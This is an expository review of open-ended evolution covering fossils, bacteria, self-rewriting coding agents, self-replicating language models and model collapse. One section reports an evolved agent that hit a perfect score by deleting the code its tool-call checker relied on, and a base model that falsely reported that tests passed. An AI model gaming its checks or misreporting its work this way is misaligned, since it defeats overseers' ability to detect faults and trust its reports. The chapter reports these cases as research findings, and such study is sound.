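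A power law in one flask is evidence of continued adaptation but not of continued novelty. Most of the changes were probably exploratory, in Taylor's terms. Citrate use arguably counts as expansive, because it required a new description of how these bacteria live but no new concept. According to Minnich and Hovde, no other population in the experiment evolved citrate use in the following 20 years.

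These bacteria have the same chemistry available as the rest of life, so a limited medium cannot explain why they have produced so few major innovations. Their flasks lack the varied habitats and other species that create new opportunities elsewhere. This fits a 1998 suggestion by Bedau and colleagues that limits of space and time might keep evolutionary activity bounded in bacteria grown in a chemostat, a vessel with a continuous supply of nutrients. The bacteria are also some of the best biological evidence that a practically unlimited medium is not enough for open-ended evolution.

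### Activity in the fossil record

In *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (1997), Bedau, Snyder and colleagues applied activity statistics, which credit components for persisting, to fossils from the Cambrian period onwards. Their components were taxonomic families, groups of related species such as the cats. They used two data sets, one of 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life and one of 3,358 families of marine animals.

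The number of fossil families and their total activity both grew faster than linearly over time, despite several mass extinctions. Mean activity per family rose until the Permian period, which ended about 250 million years ago, then showed no further trend. Bedau and colleagues later classified the fossil record as unbounded based on this pattern.

Bedau and colleagues compared the fossils with two simple simulations. In Evita, self-copying programs competed only by reproducing faster. In Bugs, agents evolved rules for moving around and collecting resources, with more than 10^31 possible sets of rules. Neither simulation showed a long-term trend in any of the statistics. The Bugs population made its main improvements in the first fifth of the run and then drifted among equally successful genotypes. Bedau and colleagues attributed the difference between the fossils and the simulations mainly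 to interactions between organisms, which keep creating new niches in nature but were almost absent from the simulations.

The fossil analysis is less secure than the simulation results because it had no neutral shadow run to show how long families would have lasted by luck. Bedau and colleagues instead assumed that a family's presence in the fossil record was good evidence that it was well adapted. That is plausible for widespread groups, but it does not show how much of each family's survival was due to adaptation rather than luck.

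Recent fossils are also more plentiful than old ones, which can make diversity seem to rise more steeply than it did. Palaeontologists call this bias the "pull of the present". It is a serious problem here because the growth in total activity after the Permian came mainly from the growing number of families. Bedau and colleagues acknowledged the bias but did not correct for it.

### Unbounded or not yet exhausted

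Bedau and colleagues also noticed that the fossil curve resembled the early part of the Bugs curve, before that population ran out of improvements. Life on Earth may be at an earlier stage, and its diversity may level off when it reaches the limits of available space and energy. They thought this less likely because organisms keep creating niches and making new resources available to others. Benton and Emerson, in *How Did Life Become So Diverse?*, likewise doubt that diversity has simply risen toward an equilibrium, because the potential for new ways of life is so great and because ecological controls are unlikely to act worldwide.

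These are good reasons to expect any ceiling to be far away, and perhaps to move as life evolves, but the planet is finite, so a ceiling remains. The fossil record can at most show that life did not exhaust its possibilities in roughly 540 million years, which is enough to meet Taylor's requirement of a practically unlimited medium.

It is harder to tell how much of this success was due to the medium. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* notes that the biosphere, unlike any simulation, is subject to the anthropic principle, which says that observers can find themselves only where evolution has gone far enough to produce them. Life with the same chemistry might have stalled at microbes on many other planets, where no observers would have evolved to notice. We also can't rerun the Earth's history with a poorer chemistry but equally varied habitats and interactions, which would show whether the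 size of the medium made the difference.

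## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own code

An agent that edits its own harness works in a very rich medium, because most harnesses are written in Python, which can express any computable procedure. The changes come from a language model that can read the code rather than from random copying errors. Since 2025, several research groups have evolved populations of such agents on programming tasks.

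The best-known system is the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for a real AI agent, so Zhang and colleagues test each rewrite on coding problems instead.

### The loop, step by step

A run starts with one agent. Its base model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment, stays frozen throughout. Its harness is deliberately simple and has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each iteration then has four steps:

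1. Pick a parent. A search program draws an agent from the archive, favouring those that score well and have few working children.
2. Propose and make a change. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and describes one general improvement. The parent then edits a copy of its own code to add it.
3. Test the child. It first attempts 10 tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
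4. Store the child. It enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

In the first step, an agent that solves a share a of its tasks and has n working children gets the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. An agent that solves only 30% but has no children has a weight of about 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to become the next parent.

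The agents can edit their prompts, tools and working methods. They cannot edit the program that picks parents and manages the archive.

### Gains and ablations

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from open-source Python projects, up from 20% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included a tool that replaces selected text instead of the whole file, and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and uses a model to choose the best.

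These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The starting agent in a later experiment, reported in *The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026), solved 52% of a 200-task SWE-bench set before any evolution because it had a newer base model.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed. One had no archive, and each agent was the parent of the next. In another, the original agent made every modification, so improvements in the children never affected how well the system modified itself. In a third, the best agent so far was always the parent.

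| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, small test set |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Without the archive, the Polyglot score did not rise. A bad change became the starting point for all later changes, whereas the full system could return to an earlier agent. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent also included two agents that scored worse than their parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

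The comparison was unfair because a SWE-bench run of the full system cost about $22,000, while a run without the archive or without self-modification cost about $10,000. The full system may have cost more partly because better agents went through more tests, but the weaker versions might have improved with the same budget. All four versions used the same programming language and base model, so the size of the medium cannot explain why their results differed.

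### A variant that disabled its own check

Zhang and colleagues also tried to use evolution to remove a fault in the base model, Claude. In very long conversations, Claude sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. It once reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had the harness add special markers to the log whenever a tool ran. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points, and the researchers hid the checking code from it.

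In a run of 150 iterations, one agent scored 1.67 by inventing tool calls less often. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage by removing the code that wrote the markers used to detect invented calls, despite an instruction to leave the markers alone. The model could still invent tool calls, but the check could no longer detect them.

Agents gamed the check in this way less often when the checking code was hidden from them, but they could still edit the logging that the check relied on. Selection can act on any part of a test that is in an agent's own code, and deleting a detector can be a much quicker way to a high score than fixing the fault.

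### Judging parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent that is good at coding tasks will also be good at improving its own code. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) found only weak support for this. On SWE-bench, the correlation between the score that guided the Darwin Gödel Machine and the best result among an agent's descendants was 0.29.

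An alternative is to judge an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. If an agent passes 4 of 10 tests and its two children pass 6 and 8 of 10, the clade's success rate is 18/30, or 0.6. The search program draws a random number for each agent and makes the agent with the highest number the parent. The number tends to be higher for successful clades and varies more for clades with few tests. After every task, the program also decides whether to test an existing agent again or create a new one, so it wastes less effort on children that perform poorly.

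On SWE-bench, the clade measure had a correlation of 0.78 with the best descendant's result after Wang and colleagues excluded the branch containing that descendant. This correlation gives more weight to agents with more test results. Without that weighting, the clade measure's lead over the comparison measure shrinks on SWE-bench, to 0.51 against 0.41, but grows on Polyglot, from 0.63 against 0.38 to 0.87 against 0.36.

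### Sharing what other variants have learned

In the first system, a discovery made in one lineage stays in that lineage. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) select two parents at a time and let each child draw on the records of both, including their past code changes and failed tasks. This resembles the joint route to complexity that Taylor described, in which several parents contribute to one offspring.

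Weng and colleagues tracked nine useful tool functions in their own system and in a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Their system's best agent combined eight of them, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent had five. That machine's population had also found the other four, but in branches that did not lead to its best agent.

*The View from Nowhere* describes a method called Population-Centered Evolution, which extends the sharing to every variant ever tested. Before the system modifies an agent, another model compares how all the variants handled one task. In one case, six of 17 variants had solved the task, ten had submitted nothing and one had submitted only tests. Allowing more retries had not reliably prevented the empty submissions. Using this comparison, the system found that the parent could finish without checking whether it had produced any code, and added such a check to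 the child.

The benefit seems to come from comparing variants. When Yan and colleagues replaced the comparison with a separate summary of each variant, the best Polyglot agent solved 56 of 60 tasks, compared with all 60 under the full method.

### Comparisons at equal effort

These later studies matched the competing methods more closely than the original ablations did. The base models, and sometimes the tasks, differ between the rows below, so only the two methods within a row are comparable.

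| Comparison | Held equal | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Resources, SWE-bench; Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huxley-Gödel against Darwin Gödel | Models, starting agent, 800 task attempts | 56.7% against 53.3% | 30.5% against 27.1% | 517 against 1,231 CPU-hours; 347 against 2,385 |
| Group-Evolving against Darwin Gödel | Models, number of agents | 71.0% against 56.7% | 88.3% against 68.3% | About $13,000 each; about $1,500 each |
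| Population-Centered against Group-Evolving | Models, starting harness, 20 children | 72.1% against 68.9% | 96.7% against 90.8% | 1.92 against 2.98 billion tokens; 0.41 against 0.99 billion |

The Huxley system leads by only about two tasks out of 60 on each benchmark, so its saving in computer time is more convincing than its higher score. Part of that saving comes from running many tests in parallel.

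The Group-Evolving result is larger, but its rise over time is hard to interpret because Weng and colleagues switched both systems from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 partway through. Some of the late improvement must have come from the new model. The comparison between methods is still fair, since both got the same upgrade.

Population-Centered Evolution has the best-controlled result. Each of its runs found a better agent than any Group-Evolving run on the same benchmark, although there were only two runs of each method on SWE-bench and three on Polyglot. The evolved harness also improved the performance of seven other base models it had not been evolved with, so its gains were not due only to the quirks of one model.

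### Making the improvement procedure editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the instructions for finding the next improvement, and the agents cannot change them. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put those instructions into the same editable program as the code that does the tasks. An agent can then change how it looks for improvements as well as how it does the tasks.

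This matters most for tasks outside programming, such as reviewing papers, because getting better at them probably does not help an agent rewrite itself the way getting better at coding may. The new system roughly matched the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains on Polyglot and also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. Its agents developed lasting memory and ways to track their own performance.

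The researchers then moved agents evolved on those two tasks to a new one, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The evolved improvement procedure helped produce better graders and accounted for nearly all of the transfer's benefit. This is good evidence that a population can evolve a better way of producing variation, which Taylor thought might help a lineage escape a local fitness peak. In the main experiments, the agents still did not control the choice of parents or the evaluation.

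### Taylor's requirements, one at a time

Robust reproduction is easy for these agents because the operator's software copies the files, starts the child and stores the result. About 51% of the agents in the main Darwin run could still edit code, which is plenty to keep a population going. But an agent does not have to survive or gather resources to reproduce, and it cannot evolve a new way of reproducing. In Taylor's terms, the agents are only partly embedded in their medium.

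The medium easily meets the requirement for a practically unlimited number of individuals, but interactions between them are much more restricted. Agents in the Darwin system affect each other only by competing to become parents, and those in the two sharing systems also pass on records of their work. None of these agents change one another's tasks or surroundings. An agent can write itself new tools, which is close to Taylor's idea of evolving new sensors and effectors, but it can use them only inside a sandbox. Taylor had suggested the internet as a richer environment for software agents, but the first Darwin agents had no access to it, as a safety precaution.

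An agent can produce offspring more complex than itself. Weng and colleagues' system added 9,663 lines of code before it reached 71% on SWE-bench. Extra code does not always add useful complexity, but nothing in the system prevents a child from having an ability its parent lacked.

Language models help most with mutational pathways. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that earlier self-improving programs had to search huge spaces of low-level code or network weights, and that language models greatly reduce the search for workable changes. Half of the Darwin agents' edits left a working agent, whereas every copying error in Hintze's 1,791-byte program was fatal. The changes can also be large. In Yan and colleagues' three Polyglot runs, the biggest single improvements were 17, 19 and 18 tasks out of 60, all from parents below the population's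 median.

Drive is the requirement these systems most clearly fail, because the benchmark does not change as the agents improve. The Darwin Gödel Machine excludes agents with perfect scores from becoming parents, so if every agent in the archive solved every task, there would be no parent to choose and the run would have to stop. The Group-Evolving rule multiplies an agent's score by the square root of its novelty, which it measures by comparing the tasks the agent solves with those its nearest neighbours solve. Two completely different programs that solve the same tasks therefore count as identical, and if all agents solved all tasks, every agent's novelty would be zero.

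The size of the medium could hardly have affected these results. The main Darwin run produced 80 new agents, and the later systems produced a few dozen per run. By a simple count, a medium with 128 possible agents would have been large enough for any of these runs. The results depended on which changes the model proposed and which of those changes improved benchmark scores.

### How varied the proposals are

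A language model tends to generate changes that resemble the code it was trained on, which makes them more likely to work but may leave most of the medium unexplored.

In a small direct test, Yan and colleagues took three situations from an earlier run, kept the agent's code and history fixed, and asked for five proposals in each. Under the Group-Evolving method, 12 of the 15 proposals changed the agent's written instructions, two changed the logic that controls a task attempt, and one added a tool. Supplying more records of individual attempts barely altered this pattern, but supplying the comparison across the whole population shifted it to eight changes to instructions, seven to control logic and no new tools.

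The model often proposed the same kind of change, and better evidence affected which kinds it proposed more than how many. In two of the three situations, all five proposals made with the population summary were of a single kind. Fifteen proposals is a very small sample, though, and two proposals of the same kind, such as changes to an agent's instructions, may have little in common.

The nine tool functions that Weng and colleagues tracked also suggest convergence. The Darwin population found all nine and the Group-Evolving population found at least eight, although their archives evolved separately. The researchers chose those functions because they considered them important, so the overlap is weak evidence of convergence in the rest of the code. Agents within a single archive also implemented the same idea in different ways. For example, several Darwin agents built finer editing tools,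 which differed greatly in how well they worked.

Language models show the same tendency in ordinary writing. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues found that a model often repeats itself when answering open-ended questions, and that different models give very similar answers. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the answers compared it to a river or a weaver. Mixing several base models in one population may therefore add less variety than expected. But these were separate answers to the same question, whereas each proposal in an evolving population responds to different code and different failures, so small differences can accumulate.

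The operator's instructions also narrow the range of proposals. The prompt in the Darwin Gödel Machine includes a request for one general improvement, advice against forcing the agent to use a particular tool, and a ban on a common type of endless loop. Some of the similarity between proposals could come from such rules rather than from the base model.

Strong evidence also shows that a language model can contribute to results that experts did not have. In FunSearch, an early example, a model writes short programs and an automatic scorer keeps the best ones as material for the next round. The system was applied to cap sets, which are collections of points with no three in a line. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues describe how it found a larger cap set in eight dimensions than mathematicians had known. Chen,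 Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, list FunSearch and a later system, AlphaEvolve, among those that have discovered algorithms useful in building AI.

A frozen model therefore does not confine a population to ideas that people already have, because selection can build on unusual proposals even if most are ordinary. However, FunSearch could check exactly whether an answer was better, and it worked on a mathematical problem where any better answer was automatically new. A coding agent, by contrast, can raise its benchmark score with methods that any experienced programmer would recognise, and most reported improvements are of that kind.

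### What happens after the score flattens

A fixed benchmark can quickly stop being informative, as it did in the longest Population-Centered run, which Yan and colleagues extended to 20 generations on Polyglot. An agent solved all 60 tasks in generation 2, counting from zero. Three more agents did the same, the last in generation 11, but the benchmark could not measure whether any of them was better than the first. One early agent was a parent of 30 of the 36 children born after it. The best agent in the matching Group-Evolving run appeared in generation 13 and solved 55 of the 60 tasks.

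Progress on SWE-bench slowed before scores reached the maximum. In the main run, the starting agent solved 34 of 60 tasks on average, and one of its first two children solved 40. The best of all 20 children solved 45, but averaged 42 when the researchers retested it five times. Picking the highest of many noisy scores makes late progress look larger than it is.

These experiments do not show whether the agents had run out of new forms. The agents might have kept changing in ways the tasks did not measure, but no result demonstrates continuing novelty. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer Darwin run would keep improving. *Hyperagents* acknowledges that experiments with frozen models, fixed tasks and fixed evaluation do not establish unbounded improvement. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that nearly all of them study improvement against a fixed outside standard.

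*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) nevertheless calls Hyperagents and a similar system "fully open-ended" because their agents can edit the procedure that improves them. That ability is not evidence that the agents keep producing anything new.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) argues that if an agent's outside resources stay fixed, including its base model and the feedback it gets, one unchanging program with the same resources could simulate the whole process, including the growing archive and every self-edit. Self-modification alone therefore cannot enable the system to solve a problem that is beyond those resources in principle, though new information from the environment can. This result limits novelty only weakly, since a fixed program may produce new forms for longer than anyone could watch, but it suggests that a changing environment could contribute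 something that further rewriting cannot.

A better test would follow the changes themselves. Researchers could apply a filter like the one in MODES, counting only variants that still have descendants several generations later, and then check whether those descendants keep gaining abilities their ancestors lacked. The original activity statistics, which count how long each variant exists, would not work because these archives keep every working agent, useful or not. The run would also need tasks that change as the agents improve. Zhang and colleagues propose evolving the tasks alongside the agents, and letting agents retrain the base model as well as rewrite the code around it.

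## Experiments with models that train their own successors

A model that trains its own successor can pass on changes to its weights, unlike agents that rewrite their harness but keep the same base model. Hintze compared several ways for a language model to reproduce, mostly using models small enough to rebuild in every generation (about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters).

| Way of reproducing | What the offspring inherits | Source of variation | Cost of one copy |
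|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file | All the weights | None | Copying a file |
| Retraining from a genome | A short program | Errors in sampling the program | Training a small model |
| Weights as the genome | The weights, slightly changed | Random changes made by a program | Copying a file |
| Teaching | A program and part of the parent's knowledge | Sampling errors | Days on a graphics processor |
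| Copying and fine-tuning | The weights and a set of texts | Changes to the texts | One fine-tuning run |

### A model that writes the program that trains its child

In the second method, the genome is a short Python program, and each generation has two steps:

1. Development. Software outside the model runs the genome. This produces a training program, which builds a new network with random weights and trains it to follow the phrase "Let there be life!" with the exact text of the genome.
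2. Expression. The software gives the trained network that phrase and samples a continuation, one byte at a time. The continuation is the genome of an offspring.

As in von Neumann's scheme, the genome is both run and copied. Mutations arise because the network assigns a probability to every possible next byte and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. If a network gave the correct byte a probability of 99.98% at each of 1,791 positions, it would copy the whole genome without error about 70% of the time. Hintze's first ancestor, which was that long, produced 43 exact copies among 60 offspring, or about 72%. A network that has memorised its genome more firmly makes fewer errors, so the mutation rate depends on how the parent's genome sets up the training.

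The outside software, Hintze's box, is also a sandbox. The programs it runs have no network access and cannot start other processes. Each can write only to its own directory and cannot read the others'. These limits protect the host computer and stop an offspring from copying its parent's model file.

The box supplies the Python interpreter, the training library and the processor time, none of which the models could make. Hintze compares this to a virus, which depends on its host cell for nearly everything but still evolves. The comparison is fair, but some of what the box supplies can never evolve. For example, the box fixes the amount of randomness in sampling, so no lineage can change its mutation rate by adjusting it.

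All mutations to the first ancestor were fatal, so none could be passed on. To show that mutations are inherited, Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which Python ignores. One viable mutant had "evs." in place of "ever" in a comment. All 20 of its offspring carried the change, and so did all 20 offspring of one of them.

Claude Opus 5.5, a large model, wrote these ancestors. When Hintze gave other models a description of what the box does, five of nine flagship models wrote a genome that replicated for at least two generations. Two of seven mid-sized open-weight models also succeeded, but none of the 18 models that Hintze ran locally did. The smallest successful model had 27 billion parameters, so the models that can write a replicator are far larger than those anyone can cheaply retrain every generation.

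### Selection for better copying

Hintze deliberately started with a poor replicator to test whether selection could improve it. Its training settings came from 48 comment lines, called genes, each holding one small calculation, such as subtracting 10 from a running total. A mutation that garbled a gene would shift a setting slightly instead of breaking the program. The learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each training step, was so low that only about 5.5% of the offspring were exact copies.

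A population of 100 such organisms then competed under a fixed budget. Each organism produced

k = (B − C)/R offspring, rounded down,

where B is its computing budget, C is the cost of its own training and R is the cost of producing each offspring. With B = 40, C = 15.6 and R = 1, in trillions of operations, the ancestor had 24 offspring. The box pooled everyone's offspring and drew the next 100 organisms at random. Nothing scored the organisms, so a lineage could spread only by training cheaply or by copying itself accurately.

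Copy fidelity rose from 5.5% to 92% in 16 generations, though the population nearly died out in generations 1 to 3, when each generation had only 7 to 12 viable organisms. Two mutations explain most of the gain. Each deleted the line break between two genes, which disabled both genes. One mutation widened the network and the other raised its learning rate. All 88 viable organisms in the last generation had inherited both mutations.

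An earlier population went extinct because its selection rule favored speed: organisms that replicated faster were more likely to become parents. A mutant that barely trained its network replicated extremely fast, so it took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population was extinct one generation later.

The successful run is good evidence that language models can evolve by natural selection, but not that they can keep producing new forms. Only copying fidelity improved, and it cannot exceed 100%. The size of the medium was irrelevant, because there are about 10^6,600 possible genomes of the ancestor's length and the population tried fewer than 2,000.

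### A controller that adapted and a story that decayed

Hintze next followed single lineages instead of populations, and had the replicators carry more than their own code. In one lineage, the genome included 64 letters that controlled a simulated agent. The agent had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Its sensors had a gap in the middle, so it could not always tell the two apart at a glance and had to remember what it had seen. Each letter had 12 possible values, which allows about 10^69 different controllers.

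The training program in this genome trained the child on eight versions of the genome, replacing each controller letter at random with a probability of about 1 in 16. The child therefore learned to reproduce the rest of the genome reliably but to vary the 64 controller letters.

The starting controller handled 47.5% of the 80 test trials correctly. Within eight steps, the lineage had beaten the best possible controller without memory, which scores 77.5%. It reached a perfect score at step 107, after the box had sampled about 2,100 offspring, and then had nothing more to gain from a better controller. A simple program that mutated the same 64 letters progressed about as fast in 30 simulated lineages, so the language model gave no clear advantage.

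Features that selection did not act on decayed. In the controller lineage, a mutation at step 2 doubled the resources needed to make a copy, and it persisted because resource use did not affect fitness. At step 97, the part of the program that varied the controller was damaged and could no longer write three of the 12 letters.

A second lineage carried a short story, and selection favoured only accurate, resource-efficient copying. The resources used per copy fell more than 20,000-fold, while the story lost its title and shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282 in 300 steps. A third lineage carried 100 facts as questions and answers. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts had mutated and the model answered 84 of the questions correctly. What a lineage kept therefore depended more on whether the material was exposed to selection than on whether the lineage could copy it. A lineage could lose even the machinery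 that had made adaptation possible.

### Weights as the genome

Retraining every child takes a lot of compute, so Hintze tried the reverse arrangement, in which the weights are the genome and the text they produce is the phenotype. The box samples a program from the weights. That program loads the parent's weights, changes a few of them at random and saves the result as the child. A sampling error can now damage one organism's program, but its offspring inherit only changes to the weights.

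The text also included a controller for the falling-block task, and organisms with better controllers had more offspring. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The viable organisms improved from 50% correct to an average of only 57% to 60%, and no population came close to a perfect controller.

Most mutations that changed the text broke the code the ancestor needed to reproduce, because that code made up 1,430 of the 2,030 bytes it produced. The share of viable organisms fell over time, and fell faster at higher mutation rates. At the highest rate, most populations died out. Biologists call this a mutational meltdown, in which harmful mutations accumulate faster than selection can remove them.

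Twelve populations at the highest rate survived by switching mutation off. In each, nearly every viable organism had come to write the characters "#0" in the middle of the line that changed the weights. Python treats everything after "#" as a comment, so the instruction to mutate no longer ran. In these populations, which Hintze calls frozen, no child differed from its parent in any weight for 20 generations.

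Hintze also tried giving every child identical to its parent a fitness of zero, but all 80 further populations died out.

### Why selection for accurate copying can end evolution

A perfect copier can never improve because it produces no new variants for selection to act on, so it is unclear why selection would favour it.

Mutation immediately reduces the number of a lineage's offspring that survive, while its benefits may come much later or not at all. Suppose that two types have equally many offspring, but one copies itself perfectly, while harmful mutations kill 30% of the other's offspring. The ratio of perfect copiers to mutators grows by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, in each generation, so it rises more than a thousandfold in 20 generations. Unless the mutating type gains a large improvement in that time, it will probably die out.

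In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) showed that selection in Avida favored mutation rates too low for long-term adaptation. They first fixed the mutation rate at different levels and found that about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation gave the highest fitness after some 15,000 generations. When they let organisms inherit their own mutation rates, the rates settled far below that level, whether they had started above or below it. They then had organisms with the best long-term rate compete against otherwise identical ones that never mutated. The non-mutators drove the others extinct in all 50 contests, in fewer than 40 generations each time.

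Evolved mutation rates came close to the best rate on a simple fitness landscape with no valleys between peaks, or only narrow ones. With wide valleys they fell much too low, because a lineage had to go through many harmful mutations before it found a useful one. Hintze's weight-copying populations had the same problem, since most mutations that had an effect broke the replicator.

Biological organisms cannot copy themselves perfectly. Accuracy takes resources, and once errors are rare, selection for reducing them further becomes too weak to overcome genetic drift. Software has no such lower limit on its error rate, because copying a file exactly takes fewer resources than copying it with changes.

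In *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves*, Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues (2025) evolved networks that generate changes to copies of their own weights. The size of these changes is inherited and can fall to zero, but the researchers built the system to always add a little extra noise, which the networks cannot turn off. They tested the method on a pole-balancing task and swapped the left and right controls twice during each run. Variation in the population rose soon after each swap, and performance recovered both times in all ten runs. None of the five other evolutionary algorithms they tried recovered consistently.

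These results complicate Taylor's case for placing as much of an organism as possible inside the medium, where it can evolve. Hintze's weight-copying organisms carried their own mutation instruction, so they could delete it, whereas those of Pedersen and colleagues kept varying because they could not change part of the mechanism that produced the variation.

A larger medium would not have helped the frozen populations, because a lineage that makes only perfect copies keeps the same genome however many others are possible. Each organism had 10,761 weights, so even if each weight could take only two values, there would be about 10^3,239 possible genomes.

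However, only 12 of 400 populations froze, all at the same mutation rate, and an outside change to the software could have restarted mutation. The safer conclusion is that any population able to control how accurately it copies itself may lose its variation, particularly if most changes are harmful and the environment is stable.

### Teaching a real model's knowledge to a child

A tiny replicator has to pass on little except its genome, but a useful language model also has to pass on its learned knowledge, which no short genome can hold. Hintze therefore tested whether a parent model could teach its child, using Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a pre-trained model with 0.6 billion parameters.

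Hintze first gave the parent extra training so that it would produce a replicating program on request. This program sampled a large body of text from the parent, then built a network of the same design with random weights. It trained that network to match the parent's probabilities for each next token (a word or piece of a word), and every so often trained it on the program as well. Hintze compared children trained on different amounts of text, up to about two billion tokens.

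The parent passed on its genome almost exactly. From about one billion tokens, most of the programs the child produced were viable, and many were perfect copies. One child's program worked well enough to train a grandchild.

Much less of the knowledge survived. Hintze measured it as

recovery = (child's score − chance)/(parent's score − chance),

averaged over seven benchmarks. On a four-choice test, where chance is 25%, a parent that scores 55% and a child that scores 35% give a recovery of 10/30, or one third. The best child recovered about a third of its parent's margin over chance.

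More training might not close the gap. The best-fitting curve levelled off at a recovery of 0.41, although a straight line fitted the data just as well. Other measures gave clearer evidence of a limit. The difference between the child's and the parent's next-token probabilities seemed to be levelling off above zero. The child also agreed with its parent least on text unlike the parent's own samples, so what it failed to inherit was mostly what the parent rarely wrote.

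The shortfall is not surprising, because Qwen3 originally learned from about 36 trillion tokens, some 18,000 times as many. Even with so little text, the best child took about two days to produce on a rented H200 processor, or three on a consumer graphics card. With five times as much text per child, a population of 100 would take about four and a half years on one consumer card. Hintze concludes that evolving a population of good copies this way is currently infeasible. Cheaper hardware could change that, but it would not by itself stop a lineage from losing rare knowledge.

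### How resampling loses rare things

Researchers call this kind of loss over repeated generations "model collapse." Suppose one sentence in a collection of 100 mentions a rare bird. A model learns the collection perfectly, so it mentions the bird in 1% of its sentences. It then writes 100 new sentences, and the next model learns only from those. The chance that none of them mentions the bird is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If none does, the next model gives the bird a probability of zero, and no later model can recover it.

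If the sentence about the bird appears, it faces the same risk again in the next round. The chance that it has disappeared is about 53% after two rounds and more than 80% after ten. By luck, it may instead become more common. But if the process continues indefinitely, one sentence eventually fills the whole collection, and the chance that it is the one about the bird is 1%.

This is the same process as random drift in a small population without mutation. No model has made a mistake in learning, and the number of sentences that the models could in principle write has not changed. Unlike the models in this example, a neural network may give some probability to text it has never seen. That can slow the loss, but it can also introduce errors that later models learn.

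Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the problem widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned each later model on text generated by the previous one. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less accurately. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real Wikipedia text, and training on generated text raised this by 20 to 28 points. Later models increasingly produced text to which the first model would have given a high probability, along with some strange text that it would never have produced.

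These results are now mainly of historical interest as a forecast for large models, since developers usually keep their real data after each generation. They are still relevant to a lineage of self-replicating models in which each model can learn only from its parents.

### What real data can and cannot preserve

In the same 2024 study, the damage was minor when each new model also trained on a random 10% of the original data. In the bird example, if every new collection of 100 sentences included ten real ones, a lost bird would have about a 10% chance of returning each round.

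Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested a different remedy, keeping all earlier data and adding each generation's output to it. They trained small language models on children's stories. When generated stories replaced the old ones, the models got steadily worse at predicting real test stories. When generated stories accumulated alongside the originals, the models did as well as before or better. Models trained on equally large collections of purely generated stories still got worse, though more slowly, so the larger collection was not the only reason for the improvement.

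A simple linear model shows why. If new data replace the old, each generation adds about the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If all data accumulate, generation i adds an error proportional to 1/i², so the total (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on) never exceeds about 1.65 times the first generation's error.

Models can lose variety even when their average error stays bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with images of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but did not stop it. The generated faces still differed in major respects such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses.

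Researchers also disagree about whether keeping old data is enough to prevent collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulation only delays collapse, and that each generation may need fresh real data. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) worked out how much fresh data would be enough in a simplified case. Their "model" estimates the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution from all the data accumulated so far, without knowing which are real and which are generated.

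They proved that the estimates converge on the truth if and only if a certain sum grows without limit. Each term is the fraction of a new batch that is real data, multiplied by the batch's share of all the data so far. If the batches are equal in size, that share shrinks roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of rounds. If 1% of every batch is real, the terms are about 0.01/t, and their sum grows without limit, though very slowly. If the real fraction also shrinks as 1/t, the terms shrink as 1/t², the sum stays finite, and some error never goes away.

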